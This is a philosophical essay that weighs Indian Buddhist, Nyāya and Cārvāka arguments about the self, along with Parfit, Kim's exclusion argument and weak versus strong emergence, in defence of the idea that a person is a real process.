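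Śrīdhara has a better argument, which is aimed at the Buddhist theory that nothing lasts longer than a moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Vasubandhu's case for this theory in roughly the following steps:

1. An effect must be something real, and a thing's nonexistence is not real. So nothing can *cause* a thing to stop existing.
2. Impermanent things must therefore end because of their own nature.
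3. A thing's nature cannot change.
4. So an impermanent thing ends as soon as it begins.

Both the first and the last step are doubtful. When someone drops a pot, the effect is a heap of shards, which is real. And a thing's nature could make it end *later*, as a candle of a certain length burns for about four hours. If the argument did work, though, no impermanent self could last even as long as it takes to say a sentence.

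Śrīdhara asks how anyone could then know about causes. The cause is gone by the time the effect occurs, so if no perceiver lasts from one to the other, "who would observe the causal connection"? The question is awkward for Buddhists because they explain persons as causal series, and it seems that nobody could have discovered this if it were true.

Vasubandhu's account of memory suggests an answer, because it holds that the later moment of consciousness carries the shape of the earlier one. Maria can think in a single moment that the shout came first and made her turn around. Similarly, a historian can know that an assassination led to a war although she was not alive for either. So a person can know about a causal connection without having been present throughout.

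Śrīdhara could reply that historians already understand what causes are, and that someone must have *experienced* one thing leading to another to acquire the concept. MacKenzie thinks this is a serious problem for a theory that allows only momentary events, and I agree. When Maria hears a tune, she seems to hear the notes *as* following one another, which is more than remembering one note while hearing the next. But this requires only that experience be unified over a short time, not that anything stay the same for a lifetime, let alone something distinct from body and mind.

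In a passage that MacKenzie quotes, the Nyāya philosopher Uddyotakara says that we are aware of "I" as directly as we are of a color, without having to infer it. Maria doesn't work out who she is by noticing certain marks and remembering that they belong to her. Direct awareness is awareness *of* something, and if Buddhists say that this something is not the self, Uddyotakara challenges them to "show us its object!"

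Vasubandhu answers that "I" refers to the continuum of aggregates. When people say "I am pale", they mean that their body is pale, and he sees no reason to think "I" refers to a different kind of object in other cases. The continuum seems like one solid thing only because we fail to notice its parts, just as a line of ants can look like a brown stripe on the ground. Someone who points at the stripe is pointing at ants, whether she knows it or not. Later Buddhists answered instead that consciousness is aware of itself.

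I think Vasubandhu's answer is good enough. Uddyotakara is right that Maria must be thinking about something. But she can think about it directly and still be wrong about what kind of thing it is, like the child who takes the sun for a small disc. As MacKenzie says, "I" can refer to the speaker without referring to an independent self.

Praśastapāda also infers a self from what bodies do. People move toward what benefits them and away from what harms them, so he thinks something must control them, as we would infer a driver from a chariot's movement. He thinks breathing requires a self, as bellows require someone to work them, and that wounds heal because the self repairs its body as a householder repairs a house. His explanation of healing was a reasonable guess at the time, but we now know that cells repair wounds without anyone directing them. Vasubandhu describes deliberate action as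 a sequence that runs from recollection through interest, consideration, effort and energy to the action itself, and asks what the self does in this sequence.

A believer in souls could answer that the self does the considering. Vasubandhu's question is still fair, because the believer has to explain what a soul adds to the considering.

### What the arguments rule out

None of these arguments proves that there is no soul-like self. Together they make a good case against believing in one, since we don't observe it and don't need it to explain what we do observe. The case against a process self is much weaker:

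| Argument | What follows if it is sound | Why there could still be a process self |
|---|---|---|
| We do not control the aggregates | Nothing in us obeys us completely | A process can regulate itself to some extent, as people do when they calm themselves down |
| The aggregates are impermanent | Nothing in us is an unchanging self | A process consists of changes |
| Without feeling, nobody could think "I am" | We cannot identify with something beyond all experience | A process self includes experience |
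| We neither perceive nor validly infer a self | We have no reason to believe in a hidden owner | We perceive many of the events that make up the process |
| Looking within reveals only perceptions | No simple self appears in introspection | The perceptions would be parts of the self |
| Everything lasts only a moment | No single thing persists | A series can go on even if none of its members does |

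The arguments for a lasting perceiver do not establish that souls exist either. Praśastapāda and Śrīdhara show that a person's experiences have to be connected across the senses and over time. A process could provide these connections, as long as it is more than a collection of isolated events.

Vasubandhu would still reject a process self, but for a different reason. He says that when we drink milk, we see a color, taste a flavor and smell an odor. These are real, but "milk" is only an idea that we construct from them, and he thinks the same is true of a person. This argument requires the further premise that a whole made of parts is never real in its own right. If that is true, neither process selves nor milk exist.

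MacKenzie accepts the Buddhist case against a soul-like self but rejects this premise. He thinks the whole and the parts of a living person depend on each other, unlike those of a line of ants. He also thinks the self is a process that is real even though it depends on many causes.

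## What Buddhist schools say about the person who remains

Vasubandhu compared a person to milk, but the older and more famous Buddhist comparison is with a chariot. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Discourse about Vajirā*, Māra tries to frighten the nun Vajirā out of her meditation by asking who made "this being", where it arose and where it will cease. She answers with the chariot comparison.

A later commentary adds "in the ultimate sense" to her statement that no being is found, only parts that go by that name. This leaves room for a being to exist in some other sense, and Buddhist schools disagreed about what that sense is.

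### Taking the chariot apart

The *Questions of King Milinda* turns Vajirā's comparison into an argument. In the translation that Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?* reproduces, the monk Nāgasena tells the king his name, and adds that it is only a common designation with no permanent individual behind it. The king asks who, in that case, wears the robes that people give to monks, and who meditates, steals or kills. If a man killed Nāgasena, he says, it would not be murder. Then he tries to find out what "Nāgasena" refers to:

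1. Nāgasena is not his hair, his teeth, his brain or any other part of his body, and he is not any one of the five aggregates.
2. He is not all five aggregates together.
3. He is not something outside the aggregates.
4. So "Nāgasena" is an empty sound, and the monk has told a lie.

Nāgasena asks how the king travelled to the debate, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nāgasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, all the parts together, or something outside them, and the king says no each time. Nāgasena replies that, by the king's own reasoning, "chariot" is an empty sound and the king has lied too. The king protests that he told the truth, because a thing with a pole, an axle, wheels and so on goes by the name "chariot". Nāgasena agrees and says that he himself goes by the name "Nāgasena" because of his body and the other aggregates.

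Nāgasena accepts the first three steps and uses the chariot to show that the fourth does not follow, so he is not arguing that he doesn't exist.

The second step, denying that the chariot is all of its parts, is more surprising than denying that it is its axle. If the king's servants took the chariot apart and left it in a heap, all the parts would be there, but he couldn't ride home. This is a good reason to deny that a chariot is its parts regardless of how they are arranged, but not to deny that it is those parts fastened together so that they roll. Neither Nāgasena nor the king raises this possibility.

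Suppose a wheelwright replaces the parts of the king's chariot one by one over several years, until every part is new. Most people would say the king still has the same chariot. Now suppose the wheelwright has kept the old parts and puts them back together. Both chariots have some claim to be the original. A judge might have to decide which one the king left to his son, but it is hard to believe that the judge could discover a hidden fact that settles the question. We already know where every part has been, and we only have to decide how to use the words "same chariot".

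The example shows that "Maria caught the train" can be true even if "Maria" does not name a special part of her or an owner behind her parts. It also shows that she could be the same person as the girl in her old photographs even if nothing in her has lasted since then.

But the chariot comparison does not show that she *has* no owner. The *Kaṭha Upaniṣad* also compares the body to a chariot, and the self to its rider. Taking a chariot apart does not show whether it had a rider. Vajirā and Nāgasena assume that there is nothing to a person beyond the aggregates. The chariot illustrates this assumption but does not support it.

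The puzzle about the two chariots may not apply to people either. A chariot cannot care which of the two we call the original, but if someone could rebuild the young Maria from her old matter, both women would probably care a great deal about which of them was Maria. A living body also replaces most of its own parts, while a chariot needs a wheelwright to do it.

### Abhidharma: persons as pots and armies

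In the centuries after the Buddha's death, scholars organized his teachings into systems known as *Abhidharma* and sought a complete list of real things. Hanner (2021), in *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya (Treasury of Metaphysics with Self-Commentary)*, describes the list in Vasubandhu's *Treasury*, the best-known work of this kind. The list has seventy-five kinds of element, including matter, feeling and consciousness, but it doesn't include persons. All but three of the kinds are impermanent, and on Vasubandhu's theory each impermanent element lasts only a moment.

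Abhidharma scholars say that the elements exist *ultimately* and that persons exist *conventionally*. The Wisdom Experience's *The Two Truths in Indian Buddhism* explains how Vasubandhu distinguishes the two. Something exists only conventionally if we stop thinking of it after breaking it up or mentally removing its properties. When a pot is smashed, we see shards and no longer think "pot". We can't smash water, but if we mentally remove its shape and other properties, we have nothing left to call "water". Persons are conventional wholes, like pots, while nations, armies and forests are conventional collections. A color exists ultimately, because however finely we divide a patch of blue, what remains is still color.

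Conventional existence is still a kind of existence. *Persons Keeping Their Karma Together* (Carpenter 2016) points out that Buddhists have to say both that ultimate truth is more accurate and that conventional truth is *true*. They can say both if conventional truths hold because of how things ultimately are. Carpenter quotes Siderits, who says that every conventionally true statement corresponds to a much longer ultimately true one, which explains why it is useful to accept the short one. "Maria answered her brother" would correspond to a vast description of sounds, moments of hearing and impulses, with no mention of Maria.

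The same approach explains how a person can persist and act. According to Infinity Foundation, these scholars thought a person gets new aggregates the way a table gets new legs. We can call Maria the same person at four and at forty because one unbroken causal series connects the child to the adult. We say *she* sees because a consciousness in the series sees, and *she* walks because the legs do.

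Modern readers disagree about how real this makes the person. Siderits regards conventional things as useful fictions that reduce to the elements. Hayashi (2016), in *Persons as Weakly Emergent*, argues that for Vasubandhu persons emerge weakly from the elements. Fletcher (2024) thinks the two readings disagree about whether reality has one level or several. On Siderits's reading only the elements exist, while Hayashi's seems to add a level that contains persons, which our moral practices give us reason to accept.

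Vasubandhu's test favors Siderits's view, since anything that disappears under analysis counts as less real. But the test is questionable. We stop thinking "pot" when we see the shards because smashing the pot destroyed it, and destroying something does not show that it was a fiction, just as killing a person does not show that the person was less than real.

### The Personalists: neither the same nor different

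The Personalists (*Pudgalavādins*) thought other Buddhists had made persons too unreal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pudgalavada Buddhist Philosophy*, they appeared about two centuries after the Buddha's death, and in the seventh century CE their largest school included about a quarter of the Buddhist monks in India. Their tradition died out along with Indian Buddhism, and the few surviving texts that discuss the person are poor Chinese translations. Much of our information comes from their opponents, so every account of what they meant is partly a guess.

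They agreed that there is no eternal, separate soul, but held that a person really exists and is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them. In *Points of Controversy*, an early debate text from a rival school, the two sides argue about whether a person exists as "a real and ultimate fact". Carpenter reports that the text describes a person who takes on some features of the aggregates but not others. Good feelings can make someone a good person, but two elements do not make two persons, and a new moment of consciousness does not make a new person.

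The Personalists thought that a person depends on the aggregates without being made up of them. Their favorite comparison was with fire and fuel. A wood fire can't burn without wood, but it is not the wood, and the logs are not parts of it in the way that wheels are parts of a chariot.

One of their arguments is that a man who smashes a clay ox has not killed anything, while a man who kills a living ox has done wrong and, as all these schools agreed, will suffer for it. But if a living ox is only an arrangement of elements, both men have merely broken up an arrangement. Their opponents could reasonably answer that the arrangements differ. The living ox includes feelings, and killing it causes pain and prevents any later pleasure. This answer does not require the ox to be something real in addition to its elements.

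Carpenter finds a better argument in the question of which elements belong together. Suppose Devadatta insults Yajñadatta, who hears the insult and punches him, causing him pain. These events form a single causal chain, but the hearing is Yajñadatta's and the pain is Devadatta's. Causal connection alone therefore doesn't determine which elements belong to which person.

Vasubandhu's defenders can say that we group the elements however is convenient. Carpenter responds with an imaginary sequel to the Milinda dialogue. The king finds it convenient to think of certain parts as a chariot because he wants to get to a meeting. But he could hardly want this unless he already assumed that he would be the same person when he arrived. Convenience presupposes persons, so persons can't exist merely because it is convenient to group elements into them. The king concludes that the grouping is convenient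 "because it is in fact so".

Siderits has suggested a way out of this circle. Reducing suffering may be a purpose that does not depend on anyone in particular, and grouping elements into persons may serve it. Carpenter doubts this, because Buddhists also say that thinking in terms of persons keeps suffering going. Siderits also replies that the elements of one person are more closely connected to each other than to anything else. This is a more promising way to distinguish Devadatta from Yajñadatta, but it relies on a real pattern among the elements, which gives Carpenter most of what she wants.

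On Carpenter's reconstruction, a person is the fact that these elements belong to each other and not to any others, rather than an extra thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a stranger reconstruction, on which a person is a local appearance of nirvana, the eternal reality that Buddhists hope to attain. A process theorist could accept something like Carpenter's version but would gain nothing from the other.

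### Vasubandhu's dilemma

Vasubandhu argued that the Personalists had to choose between a soul and a mere name. The argument appears in Stcherbatsky (1919), in *The Soul theory of the Buddhists*, a translation of the last chapter of the *Treasury*. With one step filled in from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs:

1. Whatever exists is either real by itself, as a color is, or just a name for a combination, as milk is.
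2. If a person is real by itself, it has a nature of its own and differs from the aggregates as they differ from one another.
3. Such a person either has causes or has none. If it has none, it is eternal, which no Buddhist can accept, and it can't have any effects.
4. If its causes are the aggregates, it must change as they change. Then it can't be what stays the same while they change.
5. If a person is just a name for a combination, there is nothing there except the aggregates, and the Personalists agree with Vasubandhu after all.

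The Personalist in the dialogue refuses to choose, saying that a person is "conditioned by" the aggregates. Vasubandhu complains that he can't understand this phrase. It might mean that we perceive the aggregates and call them a person, but then a person is like milk. It might instead mean that the aggregates are the reason for using the word "person", but this raises the same difficulty.

The Personalist answers that a person is conditioned by the aggregates as fire is by fuel. He says that if fire and fuel were entirely different, fuel would contain no heat, and if they were the same, the thing being burned would also be the thing burning it. Vasubandhu asks him what fire and fuel are. If fire comes from wood as curds come from milk, it exists later than the wood and is a separate, impermanent thing. If fire is the heat in the burning wood and fuel is the wood's other material elements,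 they exist at the same time but are still different things.

This is a good argument against the comparison with fire, but it works only if we have to count fire and fuel as either one thing or two, and this assumption goes back to the first step. As Carpenter explains, Abhidharma scholars did not think an arrangement could be real in the way its members are. They treated a relation between two elements either as one more element or as something we add in thought. She thinks the Personalists wanted to make a single exception to this scheme and keep the rest. The scheme had no word for what they wanted to add, so they could only say what a person is not.

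The fourth step of the dilemma would not defeat a modern process self. The Personalists needed something that keeps its identity from one life to the next while the aggregates change, so it was a problem for them if a person changes too. A process theorist accepts that the self changes. She thinks Maria at forty is a later stage of the process that included Maria at four, and this doesn't require anything in Maria to have stayed the same.

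She does have to reject the first two steps. Suppose Maria and her brother have a conversation. It is not a third thing in addition to the people and their words, but it is not just the words either, since the same words in a random order would not be a conversation. Maria's question leads to her brother's answer whether or not anyone has a name for what they are doing. So the conversation is neither real by itself, in Vasubandhu's sense, nor merely a name.

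Vasubandhu could reply that each remark causes the next and that "conversation" is only our label for the series. He accepts causal series, so he can't deny that the order of the remarks is real, but he denies that a series with a real order is ever a single thing. He gives no reason for this in the dilemma, because its first step already assumes it.

However, if a process theorist rejects that step and says that conversations are real because their parts stand in real relations, she must say the same of chariots, and probably of milk. She may not mind this. But if she wants to say that a person is more real than a glass of milk, she needs an argument that applies to persons and not to milk.

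### Candrakīrti: nothing exists on its own

Candrakīrti, of the Madhyamaka ("Middle Way") school, agreed with Vasubandhu that persons exist only conventionally, but he said the same of the elements.

In *Introduction to the Middle Way*, Candrakīrti considers seven ways in which a chariot might be related to its parts. It might be different from them, be the same as them, own them, be in them, contain them, be the collection of them, or be their arrangement. He rejects all seven, including the arrangement, which Nāgasena and the king left out. He argues that the chariot can't be the arrangement because the parts of a finished chariot are just as they were before anyone assembled them, when there was no chariot. This is unconvincing, because although each wheel has kept its shape, the wheels are now on the axle, so the arrangement of the parts has visibly changed.

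On the Abhidharma view, a person depends on the aggregates, but the aggregates do not depend on the person. According to Infinity Foundation, Candrakīrti thought that the dependence goes both ways. For example, neither a person nor consciousness can exist without the other. In his view, when Maria says "I", she refers to herself as people conceive of her, not really to her aggregates or to the Personalists' mysterious extra entity.

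This is plausible for some of the aggregates. Maria's urge to turn around when she hears her name could hardly occur without a body to turn or a history of answering to that name. It is less plausible for matter, since the calcium in her bones existed before she did. Candrakīrti could say that the calcium was not yet part of *her*, but this only shows that the description "part of Maria" depends on Maria.

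One might also object that the dependence is circular. If persons get their existence from the aggregates and the aggregates get theirs from persons, it is unclear how either came to exist. Candrakīrti would answer that this objection assumes that something has to exist on its own, which he denies. Two playing cards can hold each other up without either being the foundation. But the cards also need a table to stand on, and he denies that persons and aggregates have any such foundation.

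If he is right, conventional existence is not second-rate, because there is no better kind. Candrakīrti warns against destroying the conventions people use to talk about chariots, and he treats talk about persons the same way. Garfield, who draws on him, can therefore say that persons are perfectly real and that their existence depends on how people think and talk. A process theorist could accept that persons and aggregates depend on each other, but she would deny that Maria also depends on anyone conceiving of her as a person, unless this just means that people's ideas of themselves and each other are part of the process.

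### Parfit's reductionism and Chadha's elimination of persons

Parfit reached a similar view of persons without starting from Buddhism. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body, and in a series of connected physical and mental events. He compares a person to a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. We could know everything the members did and still be unable to say whether they revived the old club or founded a new one, but there would be nothing more to find out. Parfit thinks questions about whether someone is still the same person can be like this.

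He does not conclude that there are no persons, any more than that there are no clubs. But he thinks we could describe reality completely without saying that persons exist. Vasubandhu would agree that an ultimately true description leaves persons out. According to Carpenter, the Personalists would disagree. They could accept that a person's existence consists in connected elements, but they would consider a description incomplete if it left out which elements belong together.

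Parfit answers the problem of Devadatta's pain by saying that experiences belong to the same life if they depend directly on the same body. Carpenter points out that Buddhists can't give this answer, because they believe that one series of aggregates can pass through many bodies. A process theorist who doesn't believe in rebirth can give it, but a body is also a whole made of changing parts, which Vasubandhu would classify with pots and armies.

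A *reduction* explains what something consists in and keeps it, as physicists kept atoms after finding that they have parts. An *elimination* denies that the thing exists, as people came to deny that there are witches. Monima Chadha, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks that Vasubandhu eliminates persons as well as selves. On her reading, he holds that experiences and actions exist but belong to no one, and he does not replace the self with a conventional person.

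Chadha (2023) argues in the *Introduction* to her book that this view can account for what conscious experience is like. She also says that it leaves our practices toward one another without a basis, and that we could not give them all up. In *Eliminating Selves and Persons*, Chadha (2021) includes moral responsibility, praise, blame and compensation among the practices we would have to reconsider. She offers the view as an alternative to take seriously, without arguing that it is true.

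Garfield disputes her reading of Vasubandhu in his review of *Selfless Minds* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He says her evidence is Vasubandhu's attack on the Personalists, who believed in a person that has causal power of its own and does not depend on convention. Someone can reject that kind of person and still accept conventional persons. Garfield adds that Jonathan Gold and Oren Hanner have found textual evidence that Vasubandhu accepted them.

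The dilemma seems to support Garfield. When Vasubandhu considers whether a person exists as a name for a combination, he says, "I too will admit it". Chadha could reply that Vasubandhu can accept the name without accepting the person, just as someone can say "sunset" without believing that the sun moves.

We can test this reply by asking whether it allows ordinary statements about persons to be true. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, Nāgasena agrees that the king told the truth when he said he came in a chariot. If conventional existence works the same way for Vasubandhu, then "Maria promised to call her brother" can also be true. In that case, Vasubandhu has explained what promising consists in without eliminating the person who promised.

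Whatever Vasubandhu meant, the arguments against a soul-like self are not enough to show that persons do not exist. One can believe that Maria exists without thinking that she is separate from her body and mind. To deny that she exists, one must also show that connected bodily and mental events never make up a person, and Vasubandhu's dilemma assumes something close to this from the start.

| View | What it denies | What remains | How real it is |
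|---|---|---|---|
| Abhidharma, as most scholars read Vasubandhu | A soul-like self, and any whole that is real in its own right | A causal series of momentary elements, which people call a person | The elements exist ultimately, and the person only conventionally |
| Abhidharma, as Chadha reads Vasubandhu | Selves and persons | The elements alone | The elements exist ultimately, and persons do not exist even conventionally |
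| Personalists | An eternal soul, and the view that a person is only a concept | A person who is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them | Ultimately real, but not a separate thing |
| Candrakīrti's Madhyamaka | A soul-like self, and anything else that exists on its own | Persons and aggregates that depend on each other | Both exist conventionally, and nothing exists in any stronger sense |
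| Parfit's reductionism | A self that exists separately from body and experiences | A person whose existence consists in a brain, a body and connected events | Real, although a complete description of the world need not mention persons |

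## When an emergent process counts as real

A process theorist who thinks that Maria is more real than a glass of milk needs an argument that applies to her and not to the milk. Many philosophers have looked for one in *emergence*. An emergent thing depends on its parts but is partly independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado. A tornado can't exist without the air and dust in it, but it doesn't need any particular bit of either, and people can understand tornadoes quite well without knowing particle physics.

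If emergence only meant having a property that none of the parts has, it would be too common to help decide which processes are real. Mark Bedau points out in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that a circle has a shape although its points have none. Milk would also qualify, because it is runny and no single molecule is. Philosophers therefore add a condition, which can be weak or strong.

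### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a state of a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rules that govern the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step.

His main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbors were alive, and otherwise dies. If a player starts with five living cells in a shape called the R pentomino, the pattern spreads, breaks up, and throws off small shapes called gliders that travel across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to let the game run, which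 shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Bedau thinks that weakly emergent things have powers, though none beyond those of their parts acting together. People sometimes say that such things add no powers, which is right only in this sense. A pattern called a glider gun fires a new glider every forty-six steps, and each glider briefly brings the cells in its path to life. The gun really does this, entirely through cells that follow Conway's rule.

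Strong emergence requires more. The British philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1925 that a whole's behavior is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how its parts behave separately or in other wholes. One of his examples was silver chloride, but quantum chemistry soon made chemical compounds look much less mysterious. The usual example today is conscious experience. Suppose people feel pain whenever certain nerve fibers fire. If pain is strongly emergent, a scientist could know everything about the fibers and still be unable to work out that their firing hurts rather than itches. It would simply be a law of nature that their firing hurts. The pain could also affect the nervous system in ways that the powers of the nerve cells do not account for.

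If Maria's self is weakly emergent, it is a pattern in her bodily and mental activity, and it acts only through that activity. If it is strongly emergent, a simulation of her brain that used only the laws its parts follow in other settings would eventually fail to predict what her neurons do when she makes a decision.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, argues that emergent properties are in danger of having nothing to do. Suppose Maria is at a residents' meeting and decides to vote for a new bicycle shed by raising her hand. Applied to her, his argument is roughly this:

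1. Maria's decision depends on the physical state of her brain. Whenever that state occurs, the decision occurs with it.
2. The decision is distinct from the physical state.
3. The physical state is enough, without anything else, to make her hand go up.
4. Her hand does not have two separate causes that would each have been enough, as a window does when two people's stones hit it at the same moment.
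5. So her decision does not make her hand go up.

Kim rejects the reply that the brain state causes the decision and the decision then causes the movement, because the decision does not come after the brain state, as an effect would. A physical chain also already runs from her brain to the muscles in her arm, with no gap for the decision to fill.

The problem remains even if the decision causes only other mental events, such as Maria's later satisfaction at having voted. That satisfaction depends on a physical state too, so Kim argues that the decision could cause it only by causing that state. He compares this to taking ibuprofen, which relieves pain by changing the nervous system.

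Philosophers have replied in almost every possible way:

| View | What it denies | What Maria's decision does |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | That the decision is distinct from the brain state | It raises her hand, because it *is* the brain state |
| Epiphenomenalism | Nothing, since it accepts the conclusion | Nothing |
| Eliminativism | That there was a decision | Nothing, because there isn't one |
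| Substance dualism | That the decision depends on the brain in this way | It raises her hand from outside the physical world |
| Strong emergence | That the physical state is enough | It contributes something that the physical state lacks |
| Weak emergence | That the decision and the brain state are separate causes | It raises her hand through the events that make it up |

Strong emergentists have the most direct reply, but little evidence supports it. If decisions had powers of their own, we would expect physiologists to find places in the brain where cells depart from the laws they follow elsewhere. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such powers. He doesn't think physics rules them out, because its basic laws could accommodate an additional force. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably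 like magic", and noticed in 1997 that its defenders kept citing the same papers, most of them about twenty-five years old. But he allows that consciousness might turn out to be strongly emergent.

The weak emergentist has a better reply. Bedau gives the example of a wave that knocks down a sandcastle and sends a grain of sand flying. The wave and the water molecules that hit the grain both moved it, but they aren't competing causes, because the wave's power consists in what the molecules do together. If Maria's decision likewise consists in many events in her brain and body, those events can't prevent it from having effects.

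Kim could object that this is just reductionism, and he would be largely right. Bedau says that weakly emergent things reduce to their parts, and that their powers do too. But reducing something doesn't eliminate it, so a process theorist who says that the self consists in bodily and mental activity can accept this kind of reduction.

An account of the parts also leaves something out. Bedau imagines a transit strike that causes a traffic jam and makes everyone in an office late. A list of every car that blocked another car could explain this, but it would not show that the office workers would still have been late if different cars had been on the road. Similarly, explaining Maria's vote by her decision shows that she would probably have voted even if one neuron in her brain had fired a little later, which a description of her exact brain state does not show.

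Ned Block (2003) asks in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* whether Kim's argument would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. If it did, Maria's neurons would have no more causal power than her decision, because the particles in them would be enough to move her hand. Kim can avoid this result by saying that a neuron is nothing over and above particles in a certain arrangement. But then a weak emergentist can say something similar about the decision.

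### The Cārvākas and the fermenting brew

The Cārvākas, or Lokāyatas ("worldly ones"), of ancient India held a view of this kind long before Broad. They denied that there were souls, other worlds or anything else supernatural. Their founding figure is the obscure Bṛhaspati, whose work survives only in fragments. Ganeri (2011), in *Emergentisms, Ancient and Modern*, dates him to no later than about 200 CE. Peter Adamson notes in *Mind out of Matter*, on History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps, that nearly everything we know about the school comes from its critics or from quotations in other works, so any account of its views involves some guesswork.

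Opponents were hostile to the Cārvākas for centuries, but educated people still knew of them in the sixteenth century. The historian Abu al-Fazl told the Mughal emperor Akbar that they considered paradise to be living as one chooses and hell to be living under someone else's rule.

The surviving lines of Bṛhaspati's text begin by listing earth, fire, air and water as the only real things. "Body", "senses" and "objects" are names for combinations of these elements. Consciousness comes from the elements "as the power to intoxicate" comes from fermenting ingredients. A brew of barley, sugar, yeast and water can make people drunk although none of its ingredients can, and nobody explains this by supposing that a spirit entered it.

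Bṛhaspati also hints at an argument, which other sources state more fully, that thought must be a quality of the body because we find it only where we find a body. This doesn't rule out a soul, because a believer in souls can say that the body only receives or expresses what the soul thinks, just as a radio plays music only while it works, though the orchestra is somewhere else.

Some critics answered that body and mind can change separately. The eleventh-century Jain philosopher Prabhācandra pointed out that a person absorbed in thought may not notice the stab of a knife, and that a man's joy at being near a lovely woman can change while his body stays the same. These are no longer good objections, because concentration and joy involve changes in the brain, which Prabhācandra could not observe.

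It is less clear what Bṛhaspati meant by saying that consciousness comes *from* the elements. Ganeri distinguishes three readings, following a classification that Prabhācandra gives:

- **Identity.** A mind is nothing but a body in a certain condition.
- **By-product.** A mind is a state of the body with no powers of its own. The Greek philosopher Dicaearchus held a similar view, on which the soul is to the body as tuning is to a lyre.
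- **New power.** When the elements combine in the right way, they produce a power to think that they did not have before.

The comparison with brewing fits the last reading best because alcohol, unlike a by-product without any effects, can make people drunk. But it is a poor example of *strong* emergence, because scientists can explain both how yeast turns sugar into alcohol and why alcohol affects the brain. The comparison is more useful as an example of a process that changes its ingredients instead of just rearranging them.

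### Ganeri's transformation account

Later sources attribute to the Cārvākas the view that the elements undergo a *transformation* when they form a living body. Ganeri interprets this to mean that the elements themselves gain powers they lack in a rock or a river. On this reading, the powers the elements have inside a living body can explain thought, but the powers they have outside one cannot.

The transformation account was meant to explain how a whole can have properties that its parts lack. If a whole can have only what its parts supply, a body can think only if every part of it thinks a little, just as it can have weight only if its parts do. The tenth-century philosopher Vācaspati thought such a body would be helpless. He compared it to a flock of birds tied together with one cord, each trying to fly in a different direction. The transformation account allows thought to come from elements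 that do not think when they are on their own.

Ganeri thinks a mind emerges more like a flame than like a tornado. The air in a tornado changes position but is otherwise the same as the air around it. A flame keeps changing the material it consists of, and its heat helps bring about the next change.

He finds an answer to Kim in Udbhaṭa, a Cārvāka of about the ninth century with a reputation for cunning interpretations. In Sanskrit, the same word form can mean "from the elements" or "for the elements". Udbhaṭa chose the second meaning and said that thought is independent and assists the elements of the body. Another source compares this to a traveler who rubs sticks together to get a spark, then uses the flame to keep new wood burning. Matter first gives rise to thought, and then the two together produce later thoughts.

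On this answer, Maria's earlier thought that the old shed leaks helps to change her brain into the later state on which her decision depends. The thought doesn't act on the brain state that it depends on at that moment, which would be circular. Ganeri adds that we can identify the later brain state only *as* the one her decision depends on, because we can't use physics alone to distinguish it from everything else going on in her head. He concludes that explaining thoughts by earlier thoughts has a limited kind of priority over explaining them physically.

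This removes the circularity, but it doesn't refute Kim. His argument already concerns a cause and a later effect, and he would say that the brain state underlying Maria's thought about the leak was enough to produce the state underlying her decision. How we identify that state doesn't matter much either. A doctor may at first describe a virus only as "whatever is causing this rash", but the virus causes the rash however it is described.

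Ganeri has a stronger reply if he says that transformed elements behave differently, so that the physics of untransformed matter would make false predictions about Maria's brain. He seems willing to accept something like this, since he suggests that minds may be the only strongly emergent systems in nature and regards this as the smallest possible departure from scientific naturalism. But then he faces McLaughlin's complaint about evidence, because nobody has shown that carbon atoms follow different laws in a brain than in a pencil.

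Ganeri thinks the hardest question is whether anything in nature corresponds to the traveler's first spark. His account describes how thought could keep itself going once there is a little of it, and he calls it a formal model, not a theory of how minds arose.

The Cārvākas also held that the self *is* the body. Ganeri calls this a "separable claim", because someone can accept that consciousness emerges from the elements without accepting that the self is the body. He compares the claim to the modern view that a person is a human animal. The Cārvākas are therefore a counterexample to the idea that anyone who denies the soul must call the self an illusion. For them, Maria's self is her conscious body, which is as real as any other physical object.

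According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ganeri's book *The Self* separates the question of what mental states depend on from the question of who *has* them. The Cārvākas would answer "the body" to both. Abhidharma Buddhists say that mental states depend on the body and that nobody has them. Ganeri says that they depend on the body and belong to a self, which cannot exist without a body but does not reduce to one.

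### Emergent persons against Garfield

Finnigan says in *Conventional or emergent persons?* (2026) that a growing number of scholars think the Buddha's denial of a substantial self is at least compatible with the existence of an emergent self. But *Empty or Emergent Persons?* (2021) argues against a reconstruction of Buddhist Personalism that treats persons as emergent entities.

*The No-Self Teaching and Emergentist Personhood*, a paper on the program of the American Academy of Religion's November 2026 meeting in Denver, uses this idea against Garfield. It attributes to him the *nominalist* view that a person's name refers to no entity in the world and is merely a conventional way of thinking and speaking. The paper proposes instead that the name refers to a real entity with new powers, such as subjectivity and agency, that its parts do not have to any degree.

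Garfield would probably reject the description of his view as the claim that "Maria" refers to nothing. He says that persons are real and that their existence depends on convention. He could also accept that persons have powers their parts lack. For example, a person can vote, but no neuron can, even slightly. Meeting this condition doesn't require strong emergence, however. Milk can meet it, because milk is runny and the water molecules in it are not even slightly runny.

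The better question for Garfield is whether a person's powers depend on how people classify things. Some do. Maria's raised hand counts as a vote only because the residents have a rule about voting. But even if nobody had any rules or a word for persons, her wish for a dry bicycle would still make her raise her arm to push at a leaking roof. An emergentist can use examples like this against Garfield without claiming that Maria has powers her body and mental states don't account for.

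### Is weak emergence enough?

A hurricane is real even though it acts only through its air and water. A process self should not have to meet a higher standard of reality unless selves are special in some way.

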